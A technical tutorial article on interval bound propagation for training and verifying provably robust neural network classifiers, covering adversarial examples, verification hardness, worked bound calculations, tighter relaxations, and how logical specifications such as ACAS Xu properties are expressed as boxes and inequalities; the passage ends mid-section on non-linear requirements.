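# Interval bound propagation for training provably robust neural networks, and why it does not extend to general logical constraints

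## What it means to prove that a trained network is robust

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes a range of inputs to a neural network and computes a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from them. It needs little enough computation to run at every training step, and researchers use it to train networks that they can then prove are resistant to small input changes. Such a proof is mathematical and covers infinitely many inputs, not just the ones someone tested.

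### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Most of this work concerns feed-forward classifiers. Such a network takes a vector of numbers, for instance the pixel intensities of an image, and passes it through a fixed series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to each coordinate. The usual activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, v), which leaves positive values alone and replaces negative ones with zero. With a single hidden layer the whole network is

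f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

and deeper networks repeat the inner step. The last layer has no ReLU. It produces one raw score per class, the logit, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. Many classifiers then turn the logits into probabilities, but that step preserves their order, so questions about robustness can ignore it. Training adjusts the weights and biases, written together as θ, to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y) that is high when the network does badly on input x with correct class y.

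An adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly. "Slightly" is commonly defined using the ε-ball around the original input x, which contains all inputs x′ that differ from x by at most ε in every coordinate, written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. This set is a box. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, each pixel may become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range, independently of the others. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted the ε-ball as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and left better notions of similarity to later work.

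Ordinary training gives almost no protection against an attacker who can alter the input. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), the paper that established IBP as a training method, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues report that a normally trained network misclassifies 0.65% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set. The error rate rises to 99.57% when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.2.

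There are too many possible perturbed images to test each one. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a picture of the digit 8 in which 84 bright pixels may each become a little brighter. Even if brightness is limited to the values a 64-bit computer can represent, this allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images.

### Writing the requirement down

Proving something about a network first requires stating the property to be proved. For ordinary software, the ideal is a proof that the program computes exactly the intended function. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that this is unrealistic for a network that recognises cats, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat picture. Researchers can still state partial requirements, and they have studied robustness the most.

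A specification is a requirement of the form "for every input satisfying the precondition, the output satisfies the postcondition". For robustness at a point x with correct class y, the precondition is that x′ lies in the ε-ball around x. The postcondition is that the correct class still wins against every other class k:

f(x′)[y] − f(x′)[k] > 0

The left-hand side is the margin. One input where a margin is zero or negative is a counterexample, and it settles the matter.

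The same form fits requirements unrelated to images. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The precondition describes a region of flight situations that is not centred on any particular example.

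Robustness in the ε-ball sense is local, so a proof for one image does not apply to the next. Researchers therefore repeat the proof for each image in a test set and report the share for which it succeeds. The proof also depends on the label used. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) test new images by checking whether the network's own prediction can change within the ball, and they note that a prediction that passes may still be wrong.

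### Estimating the worst case from below and from above

Training for robustness means minimising the loss at the worst point of each ε-ball, where ordinary training minimises it at x itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of max { L(θ, x′, y) : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε }

The attacker's problem is the inner maximisation, and the trainer's is the outer minimisation, which gradient descent handles as in any other training. The maximisation is harder because the loss has many local maxima as a function of x′, and finding the true maximum generally takes too much computation.

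Adversarial training replaces the inner maximum with the worst point that a search can find. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts somewhere in the ball and repeats

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) )

where the gradient is taken with respect to the input, α is a step size, and Π returns any coordinate that has strayed outside the ball to its boundary. The network then trains on the x′ that comes out.

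Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that this search works well. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, even though the final points lay far apart. They therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss.

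Such maxima do exist. Gowal and colleagues give the example of an image of an eight and a small convolutional network that appears robust at ε = 0.1. They ran 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network classifies as a "two". We can't tell from one image how often PGD fails, and the failures may be rare. For the MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP, the error rate under PGD at ε = 0.1 is only 0.12 percentage points below the bound from exact verification. But a guarantee has to cover rare cases too, so a search that finds no misclassified image does not provide one.

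Certified training approaches the same inner maximum from the other side. It computes a number that the loss provably cannot exceed anywhere in the ball, and minimises that number. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the two approaches as under- and over-approximations of one quantity:

loss at the PGD point ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified upper bound

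When training reduces the upper bound, the true worst case must stay below it. Reducing the lower estimate gives no such guarantee, because bad inputs may only have become harder to find. However, the upper bound can be far above the true worst case, and training then penalizes the network for failures that no input in the ball would cause.

### Why exact proof is expensive

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to decide whether the network satisfies the specification. It is sound if it never reports that a specification holds when it doesn't. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every specification that holds and refutes every one that doesn't. A verifier must be sound to provide a guarantee. Completeness is also desirable, but it takes a lot of computation.

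ReLUs make verification computationally hard. Each one is either active, passing its value through, or inactive, giving zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and checking a linear property is easy. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and the collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for these networks, is sound and complete. It works in practice because it can leave the states of most ReLUs open and split into cases only when necessary.

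No cleverness is likely to remove the worst case, because the problem is NP-hard: a method that solved every instance quickly would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Katz and colleagues showed this by turning a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all of them. Write true as 1 and false as 0. "Not q" becomes 1 − q, and a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

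1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. That is a single ReLU with some arithmetic around it. Add up all the clauses, and the network's output equals the number of clauses exactly when the formula is satisfied. So anyone who can decide whether some input drives the network to that output can solve 3-SAT. In verification the input in question is a counterexample, and proving a specification means showing that there is none.

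The argument had a gap, since a network accepts any real number as input and not only 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a small component meant to exclude the values in between, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that intermediate values slip through it. Their replacement computes

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also found that the hardness survives severe simplification: one hidden layer and one output are enough. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the result to networks that use no activation other than ReLU. On the brighter side, Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, which confirms that the difficulty lies in the on-off pattern and not in the size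 of the input space.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and solvers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. But Kaulen and colleagues report that, within a reasonable computing budget, solvers often cannot determine whether difficult properties hold. Running an exact solver on every example at every training step is infeasible.

### What an incomplete verifier gives up

The alternative is to keep soundness and drop completeness. An incomplete verifier replaces the exact set of values that the network can produce with a larger, simpler set, called a relaxation. If every point of the larger set satisfies the postcondition, so does every real output. If some point violates it, the result is inconclusive, because that point may not correspond to any input. Wong and Kolter note that a system that screens inputs with their method flags every adversarial example within the chosen ball, along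 with some harmless inputs.

Gehr and colleagues give an example using the function that maps (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂). For the four inputs (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), the first output is −1, 1, −1 and 2, so the property "the first output is at least −2" is true. The smallest box containing these inputs has x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 1 and 3. It also contains (0, 3), where the first output is −3, so a verifier that uses boxes cannot prove the property. A zonotope is a shape whose sides can slant, so it can represent the fact that x₁ and x₂ tend to rise together. It gives a lower bound of −2, which proves the property.

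More precise shapes require more computation, and most early research on certified training tried to find the right balance between precision and computation.

### Where interval bound propagation came from

Interval arithmetic is much older than its use on neural networks. For the rules of calculating with intervals in place of numbers, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, cite work by Moore from 1966. Program analysts later developed abstract interpretation, a general theory of running a program on a simplified description of many inputs at once, such as intervals. Gehr and colleagues applied that theory to neural networks and verified convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons, but only after training. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, made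 the analysis part of training. Wong and Kolter developed a different method of certified training. They relaxed each ReLU to a small set of linear inequalities, which turns the search for the worst margin into a linear program. They avoided solving this program by using its dual, since any feasible solution of the dual gives a guaranteed bound. Gowal and colleagues returned to plain intervals, whose bounds take about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. With a different loss from that of Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, and a schedule that raises ε slowly during training, they got better results on most benchmarks than the more elaborate methods. Their peer-reviewed version appeared as *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019).

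That outcome surprised people, since boxes are about the crudest relaxation available, but it has lasted. In August 2026, Kaulen and colleagues still found IBP at the core of the leading certified training methods. Anyone who wants a network that provably meets a requirement therefore needs to know how to train with intervals and which requirements intervals can handle.

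## Propagating intervals through a network

IBP computes a new box at each step of a network, in order. The first box is the precondition, usually the ε-ball with lower corner x − ε and upper corner x + ε, and the last box contains the logits. A feed-forward classifier has two kinds of step, affine layers (multiply by weights, add biases) and activations, and the rule for each is short enough to apply by hand.

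### The two rules

Let l and u be the vectors of lower and upper bounds on the inputs to an affine layer. The box has centre μ = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2, and Gowal and colleagues compute the next centre and radius as

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. To see why this works, consider a single output, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias. Input j can move at most rⱼ away from its centre, and this shifts the sum by at most |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ. All these shifts can go upwards together: put each input at its upper end if its weight is positive and at its lower end if its weight is negative. So for one output of one affine layer, the bounds are exact. Convolutions are affine too, and the same rule covers them.

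Activations are easier to bound because ReLU, tanh and sigmoid never decrease as their input grows. Their smallest and largest outputs over an interval [l, u] therefore occur at its endpoints, and the interval becomes [σ(l), σ(u)], where σ is the activation function.

Each rule returns a box that contains every value its step can produce from the box it receives. Applying the rules in sequence gives a final box that contains every output the network can produce from the first box, so the method is sound.

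The affine rule also has a version that works directly with the endpoints. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, write it as

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. The result is identical, but this version needs four matrix multiplications per layer and the centre-radius version needs two. That is why Gowal and colleagues switch to centres and radii for affine layers and back to endpoints for activations, and it explains the cost of about two ordinary runs of the network. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took them 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds, and the method of Wong and Kolter, in a later and faster version, took two minutes. The bounds are also built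 from the same operations as the network itself. As Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, points out, standard software can therefore differentiate them with respect to the weights, which is what training requires.

The guarantee holds for exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the rounded value of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that a verifier adds the terms in its own order, and concludes that such bounds are not sound in general for the deployed network.

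### A network worked by hand

Take a classifier with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z_A = a₁ + a₂, z_B = a₁ − a₂ − 0.3

Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the task is to prove that A always wins. The rules give:

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 0.5 | 0.1 | [0.4, 0.6] |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.0 | 0.2 | [0.8, 1.2] |
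| x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 0.2 | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| a₁ | 1.0 | 0.2 | [0.8, 1.2] |
| a₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | [0, 0.2] |
| z_A | 1.1 | 0.3 | [0.8, 1.4] |
| z_B | 0.6 | 0.3 | [0.3, 0.9] |

The simplest test subtracts the highest value of the other logit from the lowest value of the correct one. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) defines the worst-case margin this way. Here the margin is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, which is negative, so the test is inconclusive.

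But A does always win. Subtracting the two formulas before putting in any numbers gives

z_A − z_B = (a₁ + a₂) − (a₁ − a₂ − 0.3) = 2a₂ + 0.3

and since a₂ is never negative, the margin is at least 0.3. The first attempt failed because it used two values of a₁ at once. The lowest z_A needs a₁ = 0.8 and the highest z_B needs a₁ = 1.2, but a single input produces a single a₁.

Tighter bounds on the individual logits would not have helped. Over this box, the exact range of z_A is 0.8 to 1.2 and that of z_B is 0.5 to 0.9, so subtracting the largest z_B from the smallest z_A still gives −0.1. The difference itself has to be bounded directly. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, that a classifier is robust on a box exactly when the tightest possible bounds on its logit differences have the right sign.

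### Elision of the last layer

The same subtraction works for any network whose last layer is affine. Suppose the requirement is cᵀz + d > 0, where z holds the logits, c is a vector of coefficients and d is a constant. For the margin of class y over class k, c has 1 in position y, −1 in position k and 0 elsewhere, and d is 0. Substituting the last layer, z = Wa + b, gives

cᵀz + d = (Wᵀc)ᵀa + (cᵀb + d)

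This is one affine function of the last hidden layer a, so the affine rule applies to it directly. If a has centre μ and radius r, the smallest possible value is

(Wᵀc)ᵀμ + cᵀb + d − |Wᵀc|ᵀ r

Gowal and colleagues call this eliding the last layer, because the separate logit intervals drop out of the calculation.

Comparing separate logit ranges subtracts (|W[y,j]| + |W[k,j]|) rⱼ from the margin for each hidden neuron j, whereas the merged version subtracts only |W[y,j] − W[k,j]| rⱼ. When both weights have the same sign, merging raises the bound by twice the smaller of their absolute values, times rⱼ. Otherwise the two amounts are equal. In the example, a₁ has weight 1 in both logits and radius 0.2, so merging raises the bound by 0.4, from −0.1 to 0.3. The weights of a₂ have opposite signs, so merging them doesn't change the bound.

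Merging takes little extra computation because it needs only one new row of weights per rival class. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) mention the same improvement in a footnote to *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and also credit it to earlier work. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, merging gave a small but consistent benefit, mostly for smaller networks.

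### Where the looseness comes from

Elision removes one instance of a more general weakness called the dependency problem. An interval gives the range of a neuron but not which inputs produce which value, so when two neurons depend on the same input, interval arithmetic lets them vary independently. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a short example in which x lies in [0, 1] and interval subtraction puts x − x in [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0.

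In a network the problem remains even when the last layer has nothing left to cancel. The absolute value of x is a small ReLU network:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x in [−1, 1], each ReLU has outputs in [0, 1], so interval propagation bounds their sum by [0, 2]. The true range is [0, 1], since a sum of 2 would require x to be both 1 and −1. Elision can't fix this, because the two terms involving x are inside separate ReLUs and cannot simply be added.

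The upper bound of 1.4 for z_A in the worked example has the same defect. It combines a₁ = 1.2, which requires both inputs to be 0.6, with a₂ = 0.2, which requires x₂ to be 0.4.

One remedy is to split the input box into pieces. On [−1, 0] the first ReLU is always 0 and the second lies in [0, 1]; on [0, 1] the roles are reversed. Both halves give [0, 1], which is exact. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves that repeated splitting brings the bounds as close to the true range as desired in a finite number of steps. But halving every coordinate of an n-dimensional input produces 2ⁿ boxes, which is far too many to process for an MNIST image with 784 pixels.

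### How the error grows with depth

Each layer starts from the box the previous layer returned, including any values that no input can produce. Two affine layers without a ReLU between them are enough to show the effect. Let both apply the same step,

(x₁, x₂) → ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2)

This step is its own inverse, so applying it twice returns every point to where it started and leaves the true box unchanged. IBP multiplies the radius by √2 in each layer, so its box is twice as wide as the true box after two layers and 1,024 times as wide after 20.

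Geometrically, the exact set after the first layer is a square standing on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has twice its area. This loss is usually called the wrapping effect. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, analysed it for layers that apply a random rotation or reflection in n dimensions. Such layers preserve all distances, yet IBP widens the box by a factor of about √(2n/π) at each one. The smallest box around the true set is only about √(2n/π) times as wide as the original, however many layers there are. With n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after three layers IBP returns a box about 500 times as wide as the original, although one about 8 times as wide would contain the true set.

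Mao and colleagues give an exact formula for networks made only of weight matrices. With two layers and an input radius of ε in every coordinate, the true and computed output radii are

true: |W₂W₁| ε

IBP: |W₂| |W₁| ε

where each ε stands for a vector with that value in every entry. In the true radius, positive and negative contributions that reach an output through different hidden neurons can cancel before the absolute value is taken. In the IBP radius they cannot. The two agree on every box only if, for each pair of an input and an output, the products of weights along all the paths between them have the same sign. A network with no negative weights satisfies this condition, but most useful networks do not.

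Randomly initialised networks are far from satisfying it. For a two-layer linear network with normally distributed weights, Mao and colleagues show that the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius falls in proportion to one over the square root of the hidden width. With 500 hidden neurons the ratio is 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide. In deeper networks the ratio falls exponentially with the number of layers. Adding ReLUs to a wide two-layer network makes the ratio about √2 times larger but does not remove the effect. The linear analysis also fits trained ReLU networks fairly well, because in the settings researchers usually study, only around 1% of ReLUs can switch between active and inactive within the box, and the rest behave as linear functions there.

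Looseness is different from width. Shi and colleagues found that under a common initialisation scheme, the average interval width grows by a factor of ¼√n from one layer to the next, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. For a layer with 32,768 inputs, the factor is 45.25. Smaller initial weights prevent this growth, but they don't change the ratio studied by Mao and colleagues, because they shrink the true box by the same factor as the computed one.

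Krukowski and colleagues tested ordinary networks on inputs near the boundary between two classes and found that even moderate perturbations made IBP return class probability intervals that ran all the way from 0 to 1. The gap was much smaller for networks trained with IBP, whose weights adapt to the bounds.

### Bounds that keep some of the dependence

Tighter methods carry more than two numbers per neuron from layer to layer. The most common ones express each neuron, at least approximately, in terms of the inputs and substitute numbers only at the end, as in the subtraction in the worked example.

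Affine arithmetic writes every quantity as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. Krukowski and colleagues illustrate it with A = 1 + x + 2y and B = 1 − x − 2y + z, where x, y and z lie in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic puts A + B in [−5, 9]. Adding the expressions first gives 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3]. Affine layers therefore introduce no error at all. A ReLU whose input can have either sign is not linear, so the method replaces it with a linear function and adds one new variable for the approximation error. On [−1, 1] it can use

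ReLU(x) = ¼ + x/2 + e₁/4

ReLU(−x) = ¼ − x/2 + e₂/4

with e₁ and e₂ between −1 and 1. In the sum x cancels, leaving ½ + e₁/4 + e₂/4, which lies in [0, 1], the true range of |x|. In the experiments of Krukowski and colleagues on MNIST, the resulting bounds were close to the spread of outputs from 1,000 random samples, which no sound bound can undercut. The computing time varies from input to input, because it depends on how many ReLUs need a new variable. A related technique, doubleton arithmetic, gave bounds of similar quality but was too slow even for a small convolutional network on the colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

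A zonotope, the shape with slanting sides, is the set of points that a vector of such expressions can reach when the expressions share their variables. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) stores a zonotope as a centre c and a matrix G with one column, called a generator, per variable. An affine layer maps these exactly to Wc + b and WG. An MNIST image needs 784 generators for its pixels alone, and each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds another. Because of the size of G, propagating a zonotope takes hundreds of times the computation of an ordinary run, whereas IBP takes about twice as much.

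CROWN, the method of Zhang, Weng and colleagues, bounds each neuron between two linear functions. If the input v of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. It then works backwards from the margin. To find a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU with its lower line where the coefficient is positive and with its upper line where the coefficient is negative, merges the result with the affine layer before it, and continues until only the network's inputs remain. The last step evaluates this linear function over the input box. For |x| the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, and the lower lines x and −x add up to 0, so CROWN too finds the exact range.

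The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN needs bounds on every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. It gets these by running the same backward procedure for each layer, which takes about Ln times as long as an ordinary run in a network with L layers of n neurons. Zhang, Weng and colleagues could process a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, which is fast enough for checking an image but too slow for training on thousands of them. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces a faster variant, CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP for the hidden neurons and the backward procedure only for the margins. This reduces the factor from Ln to roughly the number of classes.

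Linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals, but not always. If the input v of a ReLU lies in [−1, 2], CROWN uses v itself as the lower bound on the output, which can be as low as −1, while the interval rule gives the exact minimum, 0. In networks trained with IBP, interval bounds can be much tighter than CROWN's. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with IBP and tried to prove robustness at ε = 0.3. The proof failed for 10.68% of the test images with interval bounds and for 65.26% with CROWN.

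## Requirements that interval bounds can express

The margin of a classifier is one case of a more general form. For a network with output z, Gowal and colleagues consider specifications that read

for every x in the input region: cᵀz + d ≤ 0

where c and d may differ from one example to the next. When the input region is a box, merging the requirement with the last layer gives an upper bound on the left-hand side, just as it gave a lower bound on the margin. If the upper bound is zero or less, the network meets the requirement everywhere in the box. The direction of the inequality is only a convention, since multiplying c and d by −1 turns "at least" into "at most".

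### Several inequalities at once

Robustness of a digit classifier requires nine such inequalities, one for each wrong class. Each inequality allows a tie between the wrong class and the correct one, but a bound strictly below zero rules it out. A single inequality of this kind is an atom, and atoms joined by "and" form a conjunction. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats robustness as a conjunction of linear inequalities.

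Conjunctions need no new technique. A verifier can prove the atoms separately, even if their worst inputs differ, because "for every x, A(x) and B(x)" is true exactly when "for every x, A(x)" and "for every x, B(x)" are both true. Disjunctions do not split this way, because each alternative may fail somewhere in the box even though at least one of them holds at each point.

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines a specification as a set of separate properties, each with its own input set and output set. A network satisfies the specification when it satisfies every property. If several atoms share an input box, IBP has to bound the hidden layers only once.

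### Choosing the box

The ε-ball gives every coordinate the same width. This suits pixels, which share a scale, but many other inputs have features on different scales. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that steers a small gliding drone. Its inputs include a pitch angle, from −0.97 to −0.07, and a horizontal position, from 0.48 to 41.71 metres. A change of 0.5 covers more than half the range of the angle but only about 1% of the range of the position, so a sensible box has a different width for each feature. IBP can use such a box without modification because the radius r in r′ = |W| r is already a vector.

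A box need not be built around a data point. Flinkow and colleagues point out that sensor readings, unlike pixels, have a physical meaning, so an engineer can state limits such as "distance above 1,000 metres" directly. One proof for such a global box covers every situation inside it. However, a wide box leaves more ReLUs undecided, and even exact solvers have difficulty with it. Katz and colleagues' solver timed out on a property that spanned the full input range of one collision-avoidance network.

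Language models represent a sentence as a vector, called an embedding. Flinkow and colleagues note that the ε-ball around one sentence's embedding may not contain the embedding of any other valid sentence. A proof for that ball would then be correct, but it would not cover any other sentence a user could type.

The output side can be a range. The drone's network has a single output, the displacement of the centre of mass, which can lie between 0.181 and 0.193. One of the requirements is that when the drone is close to its intended path and has a suitable pitch angle,

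0.184 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.19

The requirement 0.184 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.19 is a conjunction of f(x) − 0.19 ≤ 0 and 0.184 − f(x) ≤ 0. With IBP, we can check it by comparing the two ends of the output interval with these limits. The precondition limits the drone's pitch angle to between −0.786 and −0.747 and its height to within 2 metres of the path. The path slopes, so the height limits should depend on the drone's horizontal position, but a box needs constant limits. Flinkow and colleagues therefore take the horizontal position from a data point.

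### Preconditions made of several boxes

Flinkow and colleagues allow "and", "or" and "not" in the precondition and translate them into set operations. "And" becomes intersection. When two boxes overlap, their intersection is also a box, with the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds in each coordinate. For images, they use this to restrict the ε-ball to pixel values between 0 and 1.

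An "or" in the precondition gives a union of boxes, which is usually not itself a box. But a requirement holds on a union exactly when it holds on each part, so IBP can be run once per box. For example, Katz and colleagues require that a distant intruder leads to "clear of conflict" for angles of either 0.7 to 3.141592 or −3.141592 to −0.7 radians, which takes two runs, one for each box.

Negating a condition gives its complement. Suppose the domain is a box with d dimensions, and the precondition is everything in it outside a smaller box. We can divide this region into boxes one coordinate at a time. For each one, we cut off at most two boxes from what remains of the domain, one where the coordinate lies below the smaller box and one where it lies above. After the last coordinate, only the smaller box is left. The complement therefore consists of at most 2d boxes, which means four for a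 square with a hole in it and at most ten for a network with five inputs.

The number of boxes can still grow exponentially when a formula combines many alternatives. For example, the requirement that each of ten sensors reads either very low or very high describes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate boxes, and each additional sensor doubles that number.

Boxes can also come from data. In *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a decision tree divides the input space by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. Every path through the tree ends in a box, and the examples that fall into the box determine its output range. Jin and colleagues chose boxes with output intervals because this form can express many practical safety properties and verifiers process it efficiently. On a measure that combines accuracy and coverage, their specifications scored up to 53% higher than human-written ones.

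Jin and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee. With 50,000 samples, an observed accuracy of 97% would imply a true accuracy of at least 96.45%, with 95% confidence. That calculation assumes the specification was fixed before anyone looked at the samples, but they apply it to the same data they used to build the tree. A more basic limitation is that a specification learned from data describes what usually happens, which may not be what an engineer wants to guarantee.

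### A worked case from collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues studied, uses 45 neural networks. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated determine which network is in use. Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ and angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories, "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The lowest score is the best, the reverse of the convention for logits.

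Property 1 concerns an intruder that is distant and much slower than the aircraft itself. In that case the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. Katz and colleagues state three limits: ρ is at least 55,947.691 feet, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, and the intruder's speed is at most 60. The remaining limits come from the full input ranges, which they list for another property. Together they give this box:

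| Input | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ (feet) | 55,947.691 | 60,760 |
| Angle θ (radians) | −3.141592 | 3.141592 |
| Heading ψ (radians) | −3.141592 | 3.141592 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 1,145 | 1,200 |
| Intruder speed (feet per second) | 0 | 60 |

If "clear of conflict" is the first output, the postcondition has c = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and d = −1,500:

z₁ − 1,500 ≤ 0

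The whole property is one box and one inequality. Capping the score does not guarantee that the network advises "clear of conflict". That would take a conjunction of four inequalities, z₁ − zₖ ≤ 0 for each of the other advisories. Five of the ten ACAS Xu properties are single inequalities or conjunctions, and the other five contain an "or". Property 2, for example, uses the same box but requires only that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option, so at least one other score must be higher.

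A property that is easy to state can be hard to prove. Reluplex proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total and more than 1.5 million case splits. IBP would process the same box in a fraction of a second, but both angles range over a full circle, so the upper bound for a network trained without interval bounds would probably be far above 1,500.

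An engineer can also easily write down the wrong box. When Flinkow and colleagues convert the precondition of property 2 into two vectors of bounds, they put the intruder's limit of 60 feet per second in the lower-bound vector. The box then contains every intruder faster than 60 and none of the slower ones that the property is about. In their drone example, they define "moving fast" as a forward velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second, but list the range of that velocity as 0.97 to 3.49. No input satisfies both, so the box is empty and every network meets the requirement. The limit would fit the other velocity component, which runs from −0.61 to −0.04. These are probably misprints and need not affect the experiments, but a verifier cannot detect such errors because it checks the network only against the box it is given.

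### Adding the requirement to the network

The left side of the inequality cᵀz + d ≤ 0 is an affine layer with one output, so it can become the last layer of the network. The verifier then only has to check the sign of one number. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes this step for any property built from linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". A conjunction becomes a maximum, since several numbers are all at most zero exactly when the largest of them is.

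Intervals handle a maximum well. It never decreases when one of its arguments grows, so its upper bound is the largest of the arguments' upper bounds, and the result is the same as proving each atom separately. However, this depends on how the added layers compute it. A network with only ReLUs can write

max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q)

in which q appears twice, and the dependency problem returns. Let p lie in [−3, −1] and q in [−2, −1]. The maximum is at most −1. But p − q lies in [−2, 1], so the ReLU lies in [0, 1], and adding q gives an upper bound of 0.

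The added steps need not be linear. Squares, products, exponentials and many other operations have their own interval rules, so IBP can continue through any formula built from them. The resulting bounds are always sound, but may be too loose to prove anything.

### Non-linear requirements

Some mistakes matter more than others. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose vision system may confuse a dog with a cat but not a tree with another car. They assign each label j a distance dⱼ from the correct label, which has distance 0 from itself, and require the expected distance to stay below a threshold t:

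Σⱼ P(j|x) dⱼ ≤ t

Here P(j|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label j, computed from the logits as exp(zⱼ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. This is not linear in the logits, but multiplying both sides by that sum, which is always positive, simplifies it to

Σⱼ (dⱼ − t) exp(zⱼ) ≤ 0

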